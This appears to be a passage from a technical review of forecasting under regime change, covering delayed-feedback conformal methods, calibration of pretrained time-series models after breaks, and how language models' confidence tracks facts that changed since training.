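For CUSUM and conformal martingales, a fixed wait for outcomes adds its full length to the detection delay. If outcomes arrive 40 steps late, CUSUM detects a shift of 2 standard deviations after about 43 steps instead of 3. These figures assume independent errors, but errors of forecasts made several steps ahead often overlap, and a monitor that ignores this will raise more false alarms.

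Delayed outcomes can multiply the time ACI takes to adapt to a break. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a natural version of ACI for late outcomes splits into separate sequences. If outcomes take five steps to arrive, the level for forecast 6 depends on the result of forecast 1, the level for forecast 7 on the result of forecast 2, and so on. Each of the five sequences adjusts to the break only through its own misses.

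With a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make the interval unbounded when outcomes arrive immediately. If outcomes arrive 40 steps late, the forecasts are split into 40 sequences, and each needs three misses, so the intervals could miss 120 times in a row before becoming unbounded. The long-run bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target also loosens, from 19/T to 19 × 40/T after T forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts, it guarantees only that the miss rate is within 76 percentage points of the target.

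In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations of abrupt shifts, longer waits for outcomes made coverage drop further but had a less consistent effect on how long the drop lasted. Some implementations also update the pool of past errors that all sequences share, so the interval width can respond before each sequence has completed its own adjustment.

Prediction-powered monitoring doesn't solve late labels, because it needs a few true labels from current cases at every step. A mortgage lender predicting two-year default can't get those labels at any price until the two years have passed. As in the subprime case, that wait makes up almost all of its detection delay. The lender could instead monitor an earlier outcome, such as missed payments in the first few months, but this works only if they still predict default in the new regime.

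## Do pretrained time-series models widen their forecasts when the regime changes?

Pretrained time-series models can shift and widen their forecasts after a regime change without retraining, because their input includes the newest values. Until values from the new regime arrive, their forecast intervals reflect the old regime and how often similar series jumped in the training data. Many of these models are well calibrated on average, but there is much less evidence about how well their intervals hold up at new, real-world regime changes.

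### From recent values to a distribution

A pretrained time-series model, also called a time-series foundation model, learns from a large collection of series on subjects such as energy, transport and sales. It can then forecast a series outside that collection without any change to its weights. The user supplies a window of recent values, and the model returns a distribution for each future step.

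*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides the models into four groups by how they represent this distribution. The examples below include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

| What the model outputs | How to get a 90% interval | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a probability curve | Calculate it from the curve, or draw samples | Moirai 1, Lag-Llama |
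| Probabilities for a fixed set of value ranges | Add up the probabilities, starting from the lowest range | Chronos-T5 |
| A set of quantiles | Use the 5th and 95th percentiles, estimating them if necessary | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM |
| Whole simulated futures | Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulations | Sundial |

In each group, the width of the interval depends on how much the values that followed similar windows varied in the training data, which can include breaks. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) note in *SynForecast* that TimesFM's training data included about three million artificial series, built from components that included abrupt steps.

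A model that has learned about rare jumps may still give nearly the same 90% interval as one that has not. Suppose that 2% of similar windows in the training data were followed by a very large fall. The lower end of the interval is the 5th percentile, so the falls make up only two of the five percentage points below it. If the other outcomes are normally distributed, the falls move the lower end from 1.64 to about 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, and it stays there whether or not a fall is near.

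### When post-break values enter the window

A simple rule shows how the window alone can change both the centre and the width of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses the window's mean as the forecast and its standard deviation as the uncertainty. If a share f of the window comes from after a shift of size d, then

variance of the window = ordinary variance + f(1 − f)d²

In the earlier growth example, the long-run mean fell from 2 to −2, and growth varied around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.15. Ignoring the few periods the fall itself takes, the rule gives:

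| Share of the window after the break | Forecast | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.31 |
| 90% | −1.6 | 1.67 |
| 100% | −2 | 1.15 |

The uncertainty rises and then falls back, even though the new regime continues. It peaks only when half the window contains data from the new regime, which would be late for an alarm.

After a step change, a good model can forecast better by recognising the change and giving less weight to earlier values. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on nine simulated processes, one of which had a structural break. After the break, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of outcomes, because the break had inflated their variance estimates. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. This made them more useful for planning,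 though a monitor that flags unusually wide intervals might have flagged the classical ones more readily.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable on some of the other processes. Its coverage averaged close to 80% but ranged from 58% to 92% across all combinations of process and series length.

Sprangers and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that recent values help only if the model uses them well. They simulated monthly series of 144 values, then made copies that were identical until a single level shift of three times the typical standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions: a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from a year earlier; AutoETS, which fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history; and NHITS, a small neural network whose window held only 18 values.

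The table shows how much the shift added to each method's error. The unit is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast within the history. Without a shift, the errors were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
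| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

None of the methods could predict a shift that came after the forecast began. Six months after a shift, AutoETS's error was almost back to normal, but NHITS's error was still nearly three times its normal level, even though a third of its window came from the new regime. Once the shift had left the window, NHITS was as accurate as before.

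This experiment measured only point accuracy, and Sprangers and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to large pretrained models. Those models have much longer windows, which give them more evidence about the old regime but also keep old values in the input for longer.

Telling a pretrained model when the break happened can improve its forecasts. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) did this for infectious disease and financial data, without any retraining, by adding the break date to the model's input as a feature of each value's position. The paper also describes how a model can handle an unknown date by averaging over the possible dates, weighted by their probability. Its theory covers only a single break in a linear task. According to the paper, developers design and train current models for windows without breaks.

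### Calibration on average

*Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models on six datasets, including hourly reviews, daily crime figures and blood glucose readings taken every five minutes. It compared them with ARIMA (a classical statistical method) and N-BEATS (a neural network), both trained separately on each dataset.

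The calibration measure uses nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. If 14% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, the error there is 4 percentage points. The pretrained models' average error was generally about 5 points or less, except on a set of monthly patent data, where every method did badly. The pretrained models were usually better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS. Unlike many image classifiers, they were not generally overconfident.

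*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a November 2026 evaluation, covered 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. On a similar measure, 11 of the models had average errors between 4.8 and 7.4 points, broadly in line with the earlier result. The two Chronos-T5 models had errors of about 10 points, and Sundial had an error of 15. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

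The evaluation also found errors that cancel out in the average. Measuring each forecast horizon separately raised the measured error by 40% on average, because some horizons had too much coverage and others too little. Grouping forecasts by predicted value revealed further problems, even after correcting for sampling noise. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile, instead of the expected 10%. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes were below its 10% quantile.

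Another result suggests that calibration changes over time. The researchers corrected the stated quantiles using a sample of forecasts with known outcomes. The correction reduced the average error by 37% when the sample came from the earliest fifth of the forecasts, as it would in deployment, and by 67% when it was drawn at random from the whole period. Either gradual drift or sudden breaks could explain the difference, and neither study measured the models' intervals before and after known breaks.

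### Traffic moving into and out of congestion

*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates calm periods from changing ones in traffic data. The researchers used speeds recorded every five minutes by 207 sensors on Los Angeles freeways in 2012 and 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. They selected the 50 sensors in each area with the most congestion in the training data and drew three random sets of 30 from these.

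They tested Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai without training them further. Each model received 14 hours of speeds from one sensor and forecast up to an hour ahead. Wang and colleagues then sorted the forecast periods by the speeds that actually occurred:

- Free flow, if every speed was above 55 miles per hour.
- Congestion, if every speed was below 25.
- Transition, if the speeds were mixed or in between.

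In free flow, the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes. Coverage was somewhat lower in congestion and much lower in transitions. Chronos-Bolt's hour-ahead intervals contained only 54.9% of Bay Area speeds during transitions. Its average error during those transitions was 11 miles per hour, compared with 3 overall.

These figures make the models look worse than a fair test would, because the labels depend on the outcomes. Suppose 100 occasions look the same at the time of the forecast, and traffic keeps flowing on 95 of them and breaks down on 5. A 90% prediction interval that covers 90 of the free-flow outcomes and none of the breakdowns has exactly the right coverage overall, but its coverage on the breakdowns alone is zero. A fair test would group forecasts by information available beforehand, such as the current speed and the time of day.

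Wang and colleagues report coverage for each regime but not the original width of the models' intervals, so their study can't show whether the intervals widened as a transition approached.

### One peak for two outcomes

Wang and colleagues attribute the missed outcomes to the shape of the forecasts. At one busy sensor, speeds cluster around 18 and 65 miles per hour. Just before a possible breakdown, traffic will probably either keep flowing or slow to a crawl. The models gave distributions with one peak between those two speeds, in a range where traffic rarely stays for long.

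Widening such a forecast slightly still leaves most outcomes outside it. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, and speeds vary around each with a standard deviation of 4 miles per hour. An interval of 15 miles per hour on either side of the midpoint contains about 2% of outcomes, and making it a fifth wider raises this to 8%. To contain 90%, the interval would have to be nearly twice its original width, and would include almost every speed on the road.

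The researchers tried two versions of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts an interval's width after each observation according to whether the interval contained it. One version uses the same adjustment for all traffic, and the other adjusts separately for each regime. For each sensor, the researchers' own correction replaces some of the model's 100 sampled forecasts with speeds that followed similar speeds in the training data. It replaces more samples when a change of regime is more likely.

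Replacing a few samples can change the interval a lot. If all 100 sampled speeds are between 55 and 68, the 5th percentile is near 55, but replacing ten of them with speeds around 15 lowers it to about 15. The table shows coverage for one-hour-ahead forecasts during transitions.

| Area and model | Original | ACI | ACI by regime | Mixture | Mixture and ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
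| Los Angeles, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Los Angeles, Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Bay Area, Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

ACI alone added at most about 3 points, while the mixture added between 3 and 16. But the mixture also made the intervals about 50% to 80% wider, so shape alone doesn't explain its advantage. It moves one end of the interval far enough to include the missing outcome. ACI didn't widen the intervals that much, at least in the version for all traffic, because the many hits in free flow kept its overall miss rate close to the target. Two separate ranges, one for each outcome, would describe the situation better than any single interval.

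A simple lookup of past speeds, with no forecasting model, gave about 82% coverage in both areas. Its average error in Los Angeles was 12.9 miles per hour, about twice that of the pretrained models, but in the Bay Area it was about as accurate as they were.

The correction works because congestion is a recurring regime. The training data contained many traffic breakdowns at the same sensors, so the lookup could supply realistic speeds and probabilities. For the first closure of a bridge, it would have had no earlier examples to use. The study shows that pretrained models can handle even a familiar change badly, but it doesn't test a new regime.

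### The financial crisis, COVID and hindsight

Economic data contain breaks that were unprecedented when they occurred, but the comparisons so far have tested only point forecasts. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) forecast six US variables, including growth, unemployment and inflation, at three horizons of up to a year. The first test period ran from 2007 to 2019, and the second from 2021 or 2022 to early 2025. The only pretrained model was TabPFN, which its developers designed for tables rather than time series.

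TabPFN had smaller errors than a simple autoregression (a forecast from the variable's own past values) in 10 of 18 comparisons before COVID and 6 of 18 after it. For industrial production two quarters ahead, its error went from 3% larger than the autoregression's to 85% larger. Most other statistical models that had done well before COVID also did poorly after it. Professional forecasters did better on several measures of real activity. After the interest rate rises of 2022, the models wrongly predicted a recession, while the forecasters did not. The later period has at most 17 quarters, so these results depend heavily on a single episode.

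Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) reached a more favourable result for pretrained time-series models in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*. They tested six of them on 120 monthly US series and found that the models did relatively better from 2020 to 2022 than before the pandemic. TimesFM also tracked the collapse in housing from 2007 to 2009, which standard econometric models missed.

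Hindsight may explain some of this success. The models' training data included the pandemic, and the developers of three models, including Moirai, list many of the test series as training data. To see how much hindsight could matter, Carriero and colleagues gave the econometric models a similar advantage by fitting them to all the data up to 2022. The econometric models had been roughly as accurate as the best pretrained models on the years up to 2019, but with this advantage they were clearly more accurate. A fair comparison therefore has to rule out hindsight, though this result doesn't prove that the pretrained models used it.

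Even with the test series removed from its training data, a model could learn about the 2008 fall in one country's output from another country's exports, because many series moved together that year. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that the size of this effect in real models is largely unknown. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of most of the models it tested haven't published exact cutoff dates for their data. Its results favoured the model with the least capacity, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

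If a model is tested only on data from after its release, it can't have seen the outcomes. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that models still get some benefit from having trained on similar data. That benefit is legitimate in deployment, but it can make a model look more adaptable than it would be in an unfamiliar field.

Leakage could distort a test of uncertainty in either direction. A model that had memorised the crisis might widen its intervals in 2007 and appear to anticipate it, or it might predict the fall confidently, with no rise in uncertainty. One solution is to restrict the training data by date. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes a pretrained economic forecasting model that is consistent with data vintages, the figures as they stood at each past date. Another is to use models such as ForecastPFN and TempoPFN, which are trained only on artificial series and therefore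 on no data from 2008. Comparing such a model's interval widths in 2006, 2008 and 2010 would test whether its uncertainty rises in a crisis.

### Are these models blind to outside events?

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that pretrained models can't handle breaks caused by outside interventions, such as a policy change or a market crash. They cite an earlier result, the Autoregressive Blindness Bound. Under this bound, any forecast based only on past values has an unavoidable minimum error if an outside event affects the outcome but leaves no trace in those values. The minimum grows with the size and variability of the interventions. Dai and colleagues conclude that after such a change a model lacks relevant information and is also "confidently wrong".

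The bound is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about confidence doesn't follow from it. A pretrained model that has learned how common such events are can allow for them in its intervals, as Pesaran and colleagues' interest-rate model does, but allowing for them this way can't show that one is about to happen.

The bound also matters less once the event has affected the outcomes, because past values then contain information about the event. TimesFM-3 had good coverage on simulated breaks, which shows that a pretrained model can adapt to a break in its window. But NHITS recovered slowly, which shows that a model can still forecast poorly when its input includes the new values. The traffic results support the argument less strongly, because the models had the current speeds, which often help predict a breakdown.

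Some pretrained models can also use several related series at once. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents one that was also trained to use outside variables. If a government announces a new tax, a forecaster could include the start date as an input. The bound then no longer applies to that event, although the model still needs some basis for estimating the tax's effect. Dai and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which a separate component uses outside information to detect when conditions have changed and passes that result to the forecasting model.

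They also propose judging models by time to recovery, the number of steps after a break until the error first returns to its earlier average. This is a useful idea, but a model can meet this definition by chance. In the growth example, the unadapted model's forecasts permanently remain too high by an average of 2. Random variation still brings a single error down to the old average about 11% of the time, so the model would appear to recover after about nine periods. Averaging the errors over several periods would largely fix this. Researchers could measure coverage in the same way to find how long a model's intervals remain too narrow after a break.

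## Do language models become less confident when facts have changed since training?

Language models become only slightly less confident when a fact has changed since training. They are more likely to decline to answer questions about new events, especially if the question includes a date after the end of their training data.

When a fact changes after training, the model faces a concept shift, meaning that the same question has a new right answer. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2022, and a user asks who governs Pennsylvania. The right answer was Tom Wolf until January 2023 and has been Josh Shapiro since. A frozen model's confidence can't fall in response to the change because the question stays the same, though it may always be lower for facts that change often.

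### Ways to measure confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so a higher perplexity means less confidence. If the two tokens of a name had probabilities of 90% and 40%, their geometric mean would be √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%, and the perplexity would be about 1.7. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

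Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. If the model answers "Wolf" seven times out of ten and "Shapiro" three times, the entropy of its answers is 0.88 bits. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Tom Wolf" and "Governor Wolf" don't count as disagreement.

A user can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A user can also ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of the token "true". Anyone with access to the network's internal activations can use labelled examples to train a probe on them, which is a small classifier that predicts, for example, whether an answer is right.

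Stated confidence is only a moderate guide to accuracy, even in recent models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence in their answers to 750 trivia questions. GPT-5.4 gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude did so 70% of the time (AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.70), compared with 50% for guessing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that stated confidence is a learned way of talking rather than a report of internal uncertainty.

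### Overconfidence from post-training

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, makes confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but the average calibration error rose by 15.8 points. Post-training caused 13.1 points of this increase, and the chat format caused the rest.

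The models were also biased towards their own answers. Each model rated its confidence in the same answer twice, once when the answer was presented as its own and once when it was presented as the user's. Confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 16 points with the true-or-false method, 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

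These questions didn't involve changed facts, so they can't show whether confidence is lower for outdated answers.

### Outdated answers and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested outdated answers directly. They collected 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, with exact dates from the public database Wikidata. From these they made 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026. They asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024.

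The study separates two kinds of wrong answer about changed facts. The first is stale recall, an answer that was once correct. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. The second is confabulation. Asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, Llama 2 gave a name that matches no coach in the club's record. The study counts an answer as stale recall only if the person had already left the post when the training data ended, as Tuchel had. It groups answers that were still right at that point separately, such as Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania.

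The average token entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for confabulated ones. So the models were less confident on average when they gave an outdated answer, but the overlap was large. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy were unrelated to whether an answer was outdated. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers. Repeated sampling didn't help much, because the models tended to give the same outdated name each time.

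Elbadry and colleagues then tested how well each measure separated all changed facts from unchanged ones, using only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the date its training data end.

| Measure | AUROC, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to recognise correct answers | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
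| Probe trained to recognise changed facts | 0.89 |

They conclude that methods based on uncertainty or correctness inherently cannot detect outdated knowledge. The entropy averages don't support so strong a conclusion. The near-chance scores probably also reflect how little these small models knew. According to the published counts, the models answered only 8% to 24% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, so they were presumably often uncertain about those facts too. A model that knew most of the unchanged facts might show a clearer difference. Nobody has yet run this experiment on the largest models.

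### What the probe detects

The probe trained on changed facts had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. This is consistent with the argument about frozen models, because the probe used labels based on a 2026 database to learn which activations tend to go with changed facts. It then applied this to facts it wasn't trained on.

A probe could score well just by recognising late years in the questions, because a fact can only have changed in years after the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore restricted the test to those years, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average.

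The researchers also compared models with different cutoffs. Llama 2's training data end a year before Mistral's, so if a coach was replaced during that year, the fact has changed for Llama 2 but not for Mistral. They gave both models the same questions about 618 such cases and scored each model's activations with its own probe. In the twelve pairs of models they tested this way, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

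The researchers take this as proof that the probe detects what a model has learned rather than some property of the question. But each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. Llama 2's probe could have learned to treat 2023 as late, and Mistral's to treat it as normal, without either probe responding to the specific fact. Repeating the comparison on facts that didn't change between the two cutoffs would help settle this.

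Even so, a probe like this could help people choose which answers to check, if someone labels enough recent changes to train it. The models seem to make little use of the signal it detects, since removing that signal from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers.

### Facts that tend to change

A model can learn from its training data that some kinds of fact change often. *MuLan* (2024) found that models were less confident about changeable facts than about fixed ones, and that a probe could distinguish the two.

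The effect is weak when confidence is measured by token probabilities. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 400 questions, half of which had answers that can change. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer could change was between 0.17 and 0.35. Asking models directly whether an answer could change worked better, and the best models scored about 0.87, compared with 0.64 for guessing.

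Knowing that a fact is changeable is a good reason to look it up, but it doesn't reveal whether the fact has changed.

### Events after the cutoff

Models' behavior changes more visibly when questions concern new events. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 23,446 question-and-answer pairs about events from 2015 to April 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 on, around the models' cutoffs. Most models also declined to answer questions about these later events much more often.

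*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the change more precisely with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. An algorithm for finding breaks in a series then located the dates when each model's accuracy dropped.

| Model | Refusals before the first drop | Refusals after the last drop |
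|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.4% | 12.6% |

Grok-4's refusals would have a 77% detection rate and a 6.5% false alarm rate if used as an alarm for new events. Gemma 3 attempted most of the questions about events it couldn't have known about.

### Dates as warnings

One reason for the refusals is that questions about events often contain dates. One benchmark question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. That date is an unfamiliar input for a model whose training data end in mid-2024, so the input has shifted as well as the facts. Developers also train models to decline questions about dates after a stated cutoff, so a model can refuse because of the date alone, whatever it knows about the event.

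*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

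*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, which used 2,226 dated US facts such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. On questions that GPT-5 couldn't answer correctly by repeating last month's value, it chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. But it claimed to know the answer to only 38% of the questions. When prompted to make a prediction and assume that the date was just before the month in question, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, while its accuracy barely changed.

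Llama 3.3 erred in the opposite direction. Its accuracy fell to chance on questions about the period after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated that it could answer questions about dates up to early 2023. In both models, these self-reports were a poor guide to which questions the model could answer correctly.

A question without a date gives no such warning. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers requires action. The model answered from older, less protective US standards and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. This is only one example, but a warning would matter most for questions like this.

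Models also aren't always cautious enough when a question is clearly about the future. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 prediction-market questions that were settled after their cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 was 74% confident on average and 69% accurate, while GPT-5.2 was 80% confident and 65% accurate. The larger calibration errors that the study reports are less trustworthy, because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes" and GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead. It gave a figure below 50% only once, although its scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times.

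In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared forecasts for earlier and later events using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Of the four Claude models tested, only Opus 4.1 had a training cutoff clearly before the later period. It scored 0.211 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those settled from mid-2025 on. A constant forecast at the average frequency would have scored 0.216 on the later questions. Opus hedged its forecasts in both periods. If it had recalled the earlier outcomes and stated them confidently, its score for them should have been far better.

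### Search and outdated documents

Searching for current information can give a model evidence that a fact has changed, but the documents it finds may also be outdated.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy. In one, guidelines withdrew or narrowed the advice to give beta blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. The researchers gave models either a current or an outdated document. Four open models followed the current document in 97% to 100% of trials.

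Outdated documents also led models to change correct answers. Under neutral instructions, a Llama model changed 30% of the answers it had got right without a document, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures were 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document.

Dates were a much weaker warning here than in questions about events. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one version and obsolete in the other. Changing the date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. The models could apply an explicit expiry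 date, but someone would have to add it to a document written before the change.

Models are even easier to mislead about events after their training cutoff, because they have little knowledge to check a document against. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news-style passages containing a false answer. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of events before its cutoff and 92% of events after it. Without a passage, the six models tested correctly answered only 1% to 10% of the questions about the later events.

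A prompt that told GPT-5.1 to check the passage and base its answer on it raised the rate at which the model adopted false answers about earlier events from 43% to 75%. Another prompt, which warned that passages could be misleading and told the model to prioritise its own knowledge, recovered most of the correct answers that had been lost. If a fact has changed since training, however, that second prompt could lead the model to give the outdated answer.

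### A simulated panel of forecasters

Repeated answers from one model can also stand in for a panel of forecasters, and the disagreement among them might measure uncertainty. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey, from 2013 to 2025. They used 2,368 descriptions of different economic experts, and each prompt included the latest data and the bank's latest press release.

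The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the median human one, but the simulated forecasts hardly differed from one another. The table shows the standard deviation across forecasters in a typical round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Growth, current year | 0.04 | 0.18 |
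| Growth, next year | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For most variables and horizons, the middle half of the simulated forecasts were typically identical. Removing the expert descriptions left the errors almost unchanged, with no measurable effect on accuracy. All 2,368 "experts" shared the same model weights and economic data, so they were closer to repeated samples from one forecaster than to a panel.

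The narrow spread would be a very poor prediction interval. From 2013 to 2023, the simulated panel's average error for next year's inflation was 0.95 points, more than 20 times its typical spread. The human panel's error was about four times its spread.

The comparison can't show whether the simulated spread widens during a crisis, because the published figures are medians over all the rounds. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so the data may have included the outcomes of the pandemic and the inflation surge. Only the six rounds from 2024 and 2025 avoid this problem, and they contain no shock comparable to 2008. Iadisernia and Camassa also collected only point forecasts. Asking a model to fill in the survey's histograms, round by round, would test its stated uncertainty more directly.
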